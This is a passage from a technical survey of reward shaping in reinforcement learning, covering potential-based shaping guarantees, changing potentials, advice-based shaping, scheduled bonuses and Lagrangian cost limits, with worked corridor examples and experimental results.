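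An agent that prefers left in every state and picks at random on 10% of its steps needs about 2.9 million steps on average to get from state 0 to the goal, while an agent that always chooses between left and right by coin flip needs 30. This potential has the same effect as starting values that are too low in every state, with a larger error nearer the goal. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high and actions have deterministic outcomes, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and then switches to others.

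The theorem does not rule out such delays, because it covers which policies are optimal, not how long an agent takes to find them. If training stops after a million steps, a badly chosen potential may leave the agent with a much worse policy than a harmless one would, even though the theorem holds for both.

### Choosing a useful potential

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the corridor, this potential is 9 for state 3, 10 for state 4 and 0 for the goal. Stepping right from state 3 then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and stepping right from state 4 earns 10 − 10 = 0, including the task reward. Stepping left from state 4 earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Because every correct step earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, the agent no longer has to work out which of its actions deserve credit.

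A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of them can be enough for shaping. Ng and colleagues tested this in a square grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that the agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Eight squares from the goal, for example, the potential is −10. They also tried half this potential, which still rises toward the goal but is too small in magnitude.

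In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many of these five subgoals it had completed. If the estimated length of the task is 50 steps, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Ng and colleagues found that shaping sped up learning, but they did not analyse which potentials would do so.

### The reward horizon

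*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines the reward horizon as the number of decisions an agent has to make before the rewards give it reliable feedback on a choice. In the corridor, an agent in state 0 has to take five steps before any task reward shows that right is better than left. If the potential is set to the optimal values, the shaping reward shows this after one step.

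They also define a critical region, the states that an optimal policy can visit. An agent that acts well in this region does well overall, even if it has learned nothing about the other states.

Their algorithm uses both ideas directly. In each state it meets, it repeatedly tries every policy that fits within the horizon, picks the one with the highest average return and fixes that policy's first action. It then moves to the next state, so learning spreads along the critical region. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. With two actions and deterministic outcomes, a horizon of 5 gives 32 policies to compare, and a horizon of 30 gives about a billion.

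Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can always cut the horizon to one without changing the best policy. The reward that does this is what he calls opportunity value, the benefit of being in the state an action leads to rather than the state the agent started from. An ideal potential gives the same reward.

To see whether the horizon also matters for ordinary Q-learning, Laud and DeJong used a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave it a shaping reward after every action, or after every 5 or 15 actions, or not at all. The average distance walked over ten runs first reached 11 metres after these numbers of episodes:

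| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The order of the results fits the theory, but a fivefold reduction is far smaller than exponential growth would suggest. Q-learning is less sensitive to delay than the theory's algorithm because it doesn't try out every policy within the horizon separately. Some of the difference may also be due to the amount of shaping reward. The walker received the average of the shaping rewards at the end of each interval, not their sum, so it received less in total when the intervals were longer.

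In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) study how shaping affects sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to find a good policy. They start from an agent that explores by seeking out unfamiliar states and give it a simple way to use shaped rewards. They prove that particular choices of shaping reduce the experience it needs without lowering its eventual performance, and their experiments support this. The result doesn't imply that an arbitrary potential will help.

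Gains can also be much smaller in large tasks than in grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards for a humanoid robot and found only a marginal improvement in learning speed. The potential-based rewards had a clearer advantage in being easier to tune, because they tolerated changes in scale much better. One would expect this tolerance, since their total doesn't depend on the policy.

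### Adding a constant to the potential

According to the theorem, adding the same constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change the best policy, because it lowers every return by c. But it also changes the reward for each step, and an agent early in training reacts to those rewards.

In a longer corridor, with γ at 0.9 and the potential again minus the distance, an agent 20 steps from the goal earns 0.9 × (−19) + 20 = 2.9 for a step towards it. A step away earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1, which is also positive. If the agent's estimates start at 0 and it steps away first, the estimate for that action rises above 0, and the agent will prefer to step away again. Adding 20 to the potential subtracts 2 from the reward for every step except the last. A step towards the goal then earns 0.9 and a step away earns −0.9, so the signs match the designer's intention.

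*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses such shifts and shows how to choose one from the task reward per step and the agent's initial action values. For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9 and the initial values are 0. Almost any action the agent tries then looks worse than one it hasn't tried, and this can outweigh a weak shaping reward. A shift of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward for each step, which cancels the −1. If the initial values were 5 instead, the estimate after each first try would fall a further 0.5 below the initial value, and the shift would have to be −15.

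Adding a single constant to the potential can't correct the sign of the shaping reward everywhere. In the long corridor, adding 20 changes the shaping reward for a step towards the goal from 1.4 to −0.6 when the agent is 5 steps away. The shaping reward equals the change in potential minus (1 − γ) times the new potential, so the second term can outweigh the first when the potential is large and changes slowly. Doubling the potential doubles both terms, so the signs stay the same.

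The problem is most serious for continuous movement in small steps, as the paper also derives. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from its goal, γ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance in metres. Moving 1 centimetre away gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−2.01) + 2 = +0.0101.

Wiewiora's equivalence implies that when values are stored in a table, shifting the potential by a constant is the same as raising or lowering all the starting values by the same amount. The shift is more useful with a neural network, whose starting values are harder to set. The 2025 paper reports that choosing the shift this way also made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning.

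## Potentials that change while the agent learns

An agent often gains useful knowledge about a task during training. A robot may map a building as it explores, or a program may learn from early attempts which positions tend to lead to success. To use this knowledge for shaping, the agent has to revise the potential as it learns. The proof for fixed potentials doesn't cover this, because a state may have one potential when the agent arrives and another when it leaves.

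### Using the potential from the time of the visit

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the program uses each state's potential from the time when the agent reached it. Let Φ(s, t) be the potential of state s at time t. A step from s to s′ then earns

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. In practice, the program has to remember the number it used on arrival and subtract that same number on the next step, even if the potential has changed in between.

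The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path, as before:

[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Both terms use its value at t₁, so they cancel, as do the terms for every later state before sₙ. After n steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ, tₙ) − Φ(s₀, t₀). As before, the first term vanishes if terminal states have potential 0 and the potentials stay bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀, t₀), which depends only on the start. The same reasoning applies from any later time t, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s, t), and doesn't change which action is best.

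For example, suppose the corridor agent starts in state 3 when its potential is 4, and reaches state 4 when its potential is 7. The two steps to the goal earn shaping rewards of 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 and 0 − 7 = −7, for a discounted total of 2.3 − 6.3 = −4. If the potential of state 4 were 50 on arrival, the rewards would be 41 and −50, and the total would still be −4. But if the program looked up the potential of state 4 again as the agent left, and it had dropped from 7 to 1, the total would be 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4, which is 5.4 too high.

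With several learners, the same argument shows that the game keeps its Nash equilibria.

### Random potentials in a maze and a game

Devlin and Kudenko tested whether an agent can converge while its potential keeps changing. Some researchers had believed that the potential had to converge first. The agent had to find its way through a maze whose best route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave +100, and the episode restarted after 1,000 steps without success. Every time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential for it at random between 0 and 50. In a second version, it drew the potential between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, so moving away from the goal tended to earn more shaping reward.

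They ran each version 100 times for 1,000 episodes, and the agents learned the 41-step route with or without shaping. Both kinds of shaping slowed learning, which is unsurprising because the noise they added was large compared with the task reward of −1 per step. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 50 is typically about 20 in size. The experiment shows that the guarantee can hold in practice for a potential that carries no useful information, but it doesn't show that changing a potential speeds up learning.

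The second experiment used the two-agent game from their earlier work, in which a gamble pays off only if both agents then pick the same action, but the safe option was worth 5 instead of 9. Each agent drew its own random potentials, again between 0 and 50. In a biased version, the potential was between 35 and 50 after a mismatch and between 0 and 15 in every other state, so a mismatch earned an immediate shaping reward of at least 19.

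Without shaping, the agents rarely learned to gamble and match (less than 10% of the time). Both kinds of random shaping made this outcome more common, and the agents never settled on mismatching. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to changes in exploration. Random potentials contain no advice about how to play, so a potential that improves on an unshaped agent does not necessarily contain useful knowledge.

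### Why starting values can't replace a changing potential

With a fixed potential, a Q-learning agent can get the same effect as shaping by adding the potential to its starting values. This doesn't work for a changing potential, because the starting values can only include the potential as it was before training.

In the earlier example, Φ is minus the distance to the goal and the step size is 0.5. The shaped agent starts with values of 0 for both actions in state 3, and the agent with adjusted starting values has −2 for both. If the potential of state 4 drops from −1 to −3 just before the agents step from state 3 to state 4, the shaped agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. Its value for going right falls to −0.35, so it now prefers left. The other agent's value for going right rises from −2 to −1.45, as before, so it prefers right.

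For a single agent that keeps exploring and learning under the usual conditions, such differences are temporary, because both versions eventually find the best policy. When several agents learn together, the differences can last, since a change in early exploration can lead the group to a different equilibrium. Resetting the table after each change in the potential would update the starting values but erase what the agent had learned.

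### Fading out a hint

A designer may phase out a potential by multiplying it by a weight that falls from 1 to 0. Whether this is safe depends on where the weight goes in the formula.

In the corridor, let Φ be twice the distance to the goal, so Φ is 2 in state 4, 4 in state 3 and 6 in state 2. This hint is misleading because states further from the goal have higher potentials. The agent starts in state 3, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 after its first step.

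The obvious method is to multiply the whole shaping reward by the current weight. Stepping forward then earns 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. After that there is no shaping, so the agent never pays back the potential it gained on the first step. The alternative is to weight each potential by the weight at the time of the visit:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Here w is the weight when the agent arrived in s, and w′ is the weight when it arrived in s′. Because w′ is 0 in this example, the agent gets −4 for its first step in either direction. The table shows the return from state 3 if the agent takes the best route after its first step.

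| Shaping reward | Forward first | Back first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| Weight applied to the whole term | 6.80 | 8.69 |
| Each potential weighted at its own time | 5.00 | 3.29 |

If the weight multiplies the whole shaping term, stepping back becomes the better choice. Weighting each potential at its own time restores the right order, with the same gap of 1.71 as without shaping.

In general, weighting the whole term adds an extra reward each time the weight falls. This reward equals the drop in weight times the potential of the agent's current state, discounted to the start. In the example, it is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 in state 2 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in state 4. The difference of 3.6 is more than the 1.71 that the agent loses by going back.

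Tests that use only helpful hints may never reveal the fault. For example, if Φ is minus the distance, the leftover reward is −2.7 in state 2 and −0.9 in state 4, which favours going forward.

The size of the drop matters too. If the weight falls by 0.001 per step and no potential exceeds 10, the leftover rewards in the corridor add up to at most 0.09. The smallest gap there between a right and a wrong move is 0.66, so the fade would be harmless even with the misleading hint.

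Keeping the weight constant within each episode avoids the fault. A potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential, so each episode has a fixed potential and keeps the usual guarantee. At a weight of 0.5, going forward from state 3 gives a return of 7.00, and going back gives 5.29.

Bahrpeyma notes that a schedule is compatible with the guarantee if the program weights each potential at its own time. The scheduled methods in the review's sample all multiply a fixed term by a changing weight instead.

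### When the potential depends on the learner

The shaping rewards cancel whether the potential comes from a schedule, a human judge or the agent's own neural network. But the theorem is about the true values of policies, and the agent works with estimates that may be out of date.

Suppose the potential of state 3 rises from −2 to 4. The correct shaped value of going right falls from 11 to 5, and the value of going left falls from 9.29 to 3.29. Going right is better by 1.71 both before and after the change. But if the agent has tried only the right-hand move since the change, it may compare a new estimate of 5 with an old one of 9.29 and go left. More experience corrects the error, unless the potential changes again first.

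An agent that observes the current potential could account for such changes. But if the potential depends on the agent's own network, the state would have to include the network's weights, and a guarantee for that larger problem doesn't apply to the original task. The theorem also doesn't cover neural network errors or the effects of learning from stored experience.

### Old and new potentials in a replay buffer

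When an agent learns from transitions stored in a replay buffer, the designer has to choose which potentials to use. Suppose the agent stored its transitions when every potential was 0, and the potential has since risen to 2 in every state except the goal. The table shows the returns from state 3 under three ways of computing the shaping reward.

| Potentials used for each stored step | Finishing | Pacing forever |
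|---|---|---|
| Both old | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| Both current | 7.00 | −2.00 |
| Old for the state left, current for the state reached | 10.80 | 18.00 |

In the last row, every step that stays in the corridor earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and no later step cancels this reward, so the best policy is to pace there forever. This can happen if a program saves the potential of each state as the agent leaves it but looks up the potential of the next state during replay. Bahrpeyma points out that no version of the proof covers this mixture of saved and looked-up potentials.

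If the shaping term uses the current potential for both states, the potential is fixed between revisions and the usual guarantee holds. Each revision gives the agent a new shaped reward with the same best policies, but the critic has to adjust to it.

Many programs store the shaped reward the agent received. Each stored reward is correct for the moment it was recorded, but the agent usually learns from steps drawn at random from different times. The potential added on entering a state may then differ from the one subtracted on leaving it, in which case the two don't cancel.

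Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, store shaped rewards in this way. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and then tested it on a real robot. Their program divides the space around the arm into 10-centimetre cubes and ranks past attempts by total reward. The potential of a cube is

(good visits − bad visits) / (good visits + bad visits)

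where good visits come from attempts in the top half of the ranking and bad visits from the rest. A cube that the arm visited 30 times in good attempts and 10 times in bad ones has a potential of 0.5. A neural network learns these potentials, so it can also estimate them for unvisited cubes.

The network changes after every episode, and the replay buffer holds the latest 10,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a full buffer contains rewards from at least 100 versions of the potential. The formula also omits the discount factor, although the agent learns with γ = 0.99. This omission has little effect here because it changes the reward by at most 0.01 per step, while the task penalty is at least 0.5 for each step away from the target.

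Over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes, the shaped agent learned faster and more reliably than the same algorithm without shaping. Stale shaping rewards therefore don't always prevent an improvement. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with one that recomputes the rewards, so it is unknown how much keeping the old ones harms learning.

### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Experts often find it easier to recommend actions than to assign numbers to states. An expert might want to encourage moving right in two neighbouring states without knowing that the first leads to the second. If both recommended actions have a potential of 1 and there is no discounting, the difference in potential is 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for the first move.

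In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such advice into potentials automatically. The designer writes the advice as an ordinary reward, such as +1 for every move right. A program then learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the negative of this reward, and uses its changing estimates as potentials:

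F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The potential here depends on the action as well as the state, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that once Φ has settled for a given policy, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. For example, if the advice is +1 at every step and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −10, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

They also claimed that the method leaves the best policy unchanged. According to their derivation, shaping lowers the value of each action by its starting potential, Φ₀(s, a), so no correction is needed if Φ starts at 0.

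The experiments seemed to support this. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice was +1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time because it learned to collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal. The agent with learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

The second test was cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, the agent with learned potentials balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, out of a possible 10,000. The average was 9,511 with a plain bonus and 5,115 without advice. These averages are for the discount factor that suited each method best. With a discount factor of 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357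 and 5,115, in the same order.

### The error in the claim

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the claim was wrong. Anna Harutyunyan, who was first author on the original paper, co-wrote the refutation.

The shaping rewards from any time t onward cancel except for −Φₜ(s, a), the potential at that time. The original derivation used the starting potential Φ₀, which is correct only for the agent's first action. The difference doesn't affect the choice of action with Devlin and Kudenko's potentials, which depend only on the state and so shift every action's value equally, but a potential that depends on the action can shift some actions' values more than others.

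Suppose an expert in the corridor wrongly advises going left and gives +2 for each move left, including bumps into the wall at state 0. For an agent that keeps going left, the discounted advice adds up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so Φ for going left settles at −20. In state 4, going left forever has a task value of 0 but a shaped value of 0 + 20 = 20. Going right has a shaped value of 10, since that move gets no advice and ends the episode. An agent that compares the shaped values therefore never goes to the goal. If it adds the current potentials before choosing, it compares 0 for left with 10 for right and goes right.

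The proof that the shaping reward equals the advice on average already implied that, once the potential has settled, the agent in effect receives a plain bonus, with all its risks. The problem didn't appear in the original experiments because they used only helpful advice and ended after 100 episodes.

Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice in a grid of four squares, where an expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method did not settle on the best policy, even when they increased exploration. The corrected version, which adds the current potential before each choice, found the best policy.

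But with helpful advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. When the advice is positive, Φ becomes more negative as the agent learns it. The correction then subtracts more for the advised action than earlier shaping rewards have added to its value, which discourages the agent from following good advice.

### Advice that influences actions instead of rewards

As an alternative, Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the advice separately. It combines them only when choosing an action, by picking the one with the highest

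Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the agent ignores the advice.

Suppose the task values in state 4 are 10 for going right and 8.1 for going left, and misleading advice adds 5ξ to the score for going left. The agent prefers left while ξ is above 0.38. This lasts 31 episodes when C is 50, but only four when C is 5.

In the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy when given harmful advice and learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent when given helpful advice. The larger grid and cart-pole experiments used only helpful advice, and in both, PIES learned faster than the unadvised agent and the corrected version of the earlier method.

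The results depend on how fast the advice fades. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C for each kind of advice and chose the best, which was 5 for the harmful advice and 50 for the helpful advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. If bad advice fades slowly, it can also keep the agent away from useful experience for longer.

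PIES also has a different guarantee from potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma classifies it among methods that recover the best policy in the limit, once the extra influence has vanished. The agent still has to explore enough after that point to correct what it missed, but the task reward never changes, so stored task rewards stay valid.

### The agent's own values as potentials

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which the agent is already trying to estimate. Several methods therefore use learned values as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a method by Grześ and Kudenko that learns values for a coarse version of the task, with fewer states, and uses them to guide learning in the detailed version. The coarse values settle sooner because each one draws on more experience.

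Bootstrapped shaping, which Adamczyk and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a more direct approach that uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. In the corridor, suppose the potential of a state is half the highest action value the agent currently estimates there. The step size is 0.5, and the agent walks straight from state 0 to the goal twice. For going right, the table shows the estimates after the second walk and the values they eventually settle on.

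| State | Without shaping | With bootstrapped shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 of 9.00 (25%) | 3.38 of 6.00 (56%) |
| 4 | 7.50 of 10.00 (75%) | 6.25 of 6.67 (94%) |

The shaped state values settle at two-thirds of the original ones, because each equals the original value minus half the shaped value. The gaps between actions in the same state don't change. In state 3, going right settles at 6.00 and going left at 4.29, which still differ by 1.71.

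The shaped estimates get closer to their final values in the same number of steps, but an unshaped agent with a step size of 0.75 would reach the same percentages. For the action that currently looks best, this kind of shaping has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1.5, so a fair comparison should also include tuning the unshaped agent's step size.

Bootstrapped shaping also can't help an agent find its first reward in the corridor. All the estimates start at 0, so the potentials are 0 too, and they stay there until the agent reaches the goal.

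Bahrpeyma lists the work by Adamczyk and colleagues among studies with a convergence proof for values stored in a table. Such a proof doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where an estimate that is too high also changes the rewards the agent uses to learn its next estimates. The review found no general analysis of when this feedback remains stable.

### Potentials from vision-language models

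A program can also learn a potential from a model that compares images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a vision-language model receives two images of a robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal, then picks the image that shows more progress. A neural network learns from these choices to score each image, and the program converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9. This keeps the potential below the reward for reaching the goal, which is 1.

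The program continually requests new comparisons as the robot reaches new situations. Each time the potential changes, the program recomputes all the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card. They tested the method on four tasks with a simulated robot arm at a table and three in a simulated kitchen, with five runs per task. For comparison, they also added the learned score directly to the task reward, without turning it into a potential. To measure how accurate the labels were, they took 100 images per task and asked the model to compare every pair in both orders. Always choosing the image in the same position would be correct 49.5% of the time.

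| Task | Correct labels | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Switch on light | 60.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
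| Open door | 48.5% | Slight improvement | Worse than task reward alone |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slight improvement | Worse than task reward alone |

On the button task, the agent learned faster with the learned potential than with a hand-designed reward that used exact positions. On the window task, the model picked the second image in 94% of comparisons, regardless of the order of the images, but the remaining information was still enough to help the agent learn.

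To study accuracy separately, the researchers replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Learning clearly improved once at least 60% of the labels were correct. Agents whose labels were all wrong started out worse than agents with only the task reward, but later overtook them. The researchers suggest that the shaping may have improved exploration. Part of the improvement in the main experiments may therefore come from having any changing potential at all. A control with random potentials would help measure that part.

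The paper cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for its guarantee. But that theorem uses each state's potential as it was when the agent visited the state, whereas this program recomputes both potentials with the latest network. The fixed-potential guarantee applies to each version of the potential separately, but this doesn't establish that the critic will converge while the potential keeps changing. Bahrpeyma records the method's guarantee as claimed but not independently verified.

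## Weights and penalties adjusted by schedule or by results

A designer can also keep the formula for an extra reward fixed and change only its weight. The weight can follow a schedule set in advance (open-loop), such as halving a bonus every 250 episodes, or change in response to measurements (closed-loop), such as halving the bonus each time the agent passes a test.

Bahrpeyma notes that scheduled auxiliary control, which Riedmiller and colleagues introduced in 2018, can be open-loop or closed-loop. In this method, a robot practises side tasks along with its main task. A program can pick the side tasks at random (open-loop) or learn from the main task's returns which ones to pick (closed-loop).

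### Fading a bonus on a schedule

The table shows three ways to fade a bonus. The linear schedule reduces the bonus's weight by the same amount each episode, the exponential schedule halves it every 250 episodes, and the staged schedule drops it in two steps.

| Episode | Linear | Exponential | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
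| 750 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the six-state corridor, a bonus of 3 per step to the right made pacing the best policy. If that bonus is gradually reduced, the best policy switches abruptly from pacing to finishing once the bonus falls below about 2.68, or a weight of 0.89. This takes 41 episodes on the exponential schedule, 108 on the linear one and 500 on the staged one.

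An exponential schedule never reaches zero. After 1,000 episodes the bonus is still 0.19 per step, which is harmless when the reward for reaching the goal is 10. If that reward were only 0.5, pacing would be the best policy for any bonus above 0.13, so the designer would have to remove the remaining bonus.

If a bonus fades before the agent has reached the goal, the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step, and its estimates for moving right sink back towards 0. If the bonus fades too late, the agent spends most of its training on the wrong task and may by then rarely try actions other than the ones it already favours.

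A closed-loop rule can adapt to how fast the agent learns, but a lucky test result can also trigger it. Suppose a program removes the bonus once the agent succeeds in at least 40 of 50 test episodes. An agent with a true success rate of 70% has about an 8% chance of passing each test. If it takes ten such tests at that success rate, it will probably pass at least one, and the program will remove the bonus too early.

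### Trusting a guess less over time

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, schedule how far ahead the agent has to look. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return available from each state. With a mixing coefficient m between 0 and 1, the agent trains on the reward

r + (1 − m)γh(s′)

and uses the discount factor mγ instead of γ. At m = 0 it considers only the next step and relies on the guess for everything after that. At m = 1 it ignores the guess and faces the original task.

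Suppose the guess is exactly right in the corridor. At m = 0, going right from state 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the agent can choose correctly without learning about later rewards. At m = 0.5, going right earns 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 immediately and has a discounted future value of 4.5, for the same total of 9.

This method gives the same action preferences as adding a potential-based shaping reward computed with γ while the agent learns with the lower discount factor mγ. The lower discount factor shortens the agent's horizon, but the mismatch with γ breaks the guarantee of policy invariance that ordinary potential-based shaping provides at the full horizon.

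Cheng and colleagues split the return that a policy loses into bias, which comes from relying on an imperfect guess, and regret, which comes from not yet having solved the modified task. A small m makes the task easier to solve with limited experience but allows more bias. The bias disappears when m reaches 1.

If the guess is within ε of the true values, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

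ε(1 − mγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10 at m = 0 and about 3 at m = 0.5. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 10, and the bound at m = 0 guarantees nothing.

How a heuristic ranks the states can matter more than how accurate its values are. Cheng and colleagues show this with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies just to the left of the start state but the best policy goes right, through a penalty. They tried two heuristics, the values of a short-sighted policy and the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the start state, but its values rise in the same direction as the true ones. At m = 0.5, the agent found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's.

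They also recommend pessimistic guesses of a state's value, because an overestimate can draw the agent to a state and keep it there. A guess never exceeds the best value in the modified task if looking one step ahead never lowers it, which is true of the value function of any existing policy.

In the main experiments, m rose during training and the program recomputed rewards from the stored raw transitions, so the replay buffer held no outdated blends. The experiments covered five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, the agent with a distance-based heuristic reached the best performance much faster, while agents with the task reward alone or with potential-based shaping struggled. On the other four tasks, the heuristic came from data collected by earlier policies. It sped up learning on these tasks too, but the gain on one was minor, and on another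 the agent may have settled on a worse policy.

Whether the schedule helped is less clear. On the hopping robot, the best schedule kept m almost constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when m stayed above 0.98. If γ is 0.99, an m of 0.95 cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. The gain on that task came from combining the shorter horizon with the heuristic, not from gradually withdrawing the heuristic.

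### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Designers often find it harder to choose the size of a penalty than to say how much harm is acceptable. A designer may know that a delivery robot should average at most 25 units of collision cost per episode, but not whether each unit should subtract 0.1 or 10 from the reward. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a penalty weight that changes during training.

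Let J be the policy's expected return, C its expected cost per episode and d the limit. The Lagrangian combines them:

L = J − λ(C − d)

The agent chooses a policy to maximize L, while a program chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If C is above d, raising λ lowers L without bound. If C is below d, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J. The policy with the highest L under the worst-case λ is therefore the one with the highest return among those that keep C within the limit d.

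In practice the agent trains on the task reward minus λ times the cost. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so a small step downhill changes the weight as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is the step size. If the cost is 40, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01, the weight λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. If the cost then falls to 20, λ drops by 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of breaking the limit.

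These adjustments are meant to change which policy is best, so policy invariance would defeat their purpose. The designer judges success by both the task return and whether the policy stays within the cost limit. But the limit applies only to the average cost per episode, so a policy could meet a limit of 25 with a cost of 625 in one episode out of 25 and none in the others.

### Why the penalty oscillates

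Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the robot can take a fast route with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, or a safe route with a return of 5 and no cost. With λ = 0, it takes the fast route. This exceeds the limit, so λ rises to 0.15. The fast route is now worth 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 4, so the robot switches to the safe route. Its cost is then below the limit, so λ falls back to 0, the robot returns to the fast route, and the cycle repeats.

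The average cost over the cycle is 20, which is within the limit, but half of the policies exceed the limit. The best solution is to take the fast route 62.5% of the time. No fixed penalty weight makes the robot prefer that mixture, because the routes are equally good at λ = 0.125 and one of them is better at any other weight.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar jump in the weight itself. If the policy stays fixed and λ is set to the exact value that minimises L, λ is 0 whenever the cost is under the limit and the maximum allowed weight whenever the cost is over it. Changing λ in small steps avoids this jump, but oscillation can return because the policy and the weight keep responding to each other.

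Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose that under a weight of λ the cost eventually settles at 60 − 50λ, but each round of training moves it only a fifth of the remaining distance. The cost then settles at the limit of 25 when λ is 0.7. The table compares the standard rule with one that also adds 0.02 for each unit the current cost is above the limit and subtracts 0.02 for each unit below it.

| Update | Standard: weight | Standard: cost | With extra term: weight | With extra term: cost |
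|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 43.2 | 1.07 | 33.9 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 22.3 | 0.90 | 23.5 |
| 9 | 1.04 | 13.4 | 0.75 | 22.0 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 16.7 | 0.69 | 23.3 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 26.0 | 0.69 | 24.8 |
| 19 | 0.59 | 28.8 | 0.69 | 25.1 |

Under the standard rule, the weight passes 0.7 by the third update but keeps rising because the cost is still too high. The policy then becomes far more cautious than necessary, the weight falls too far, and the cost goes over the limit again.

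### Borrowing from control engineering

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard rule is what engineers call integral control. It adds up past errors and responds only to their sum. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current error as in the table, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising:

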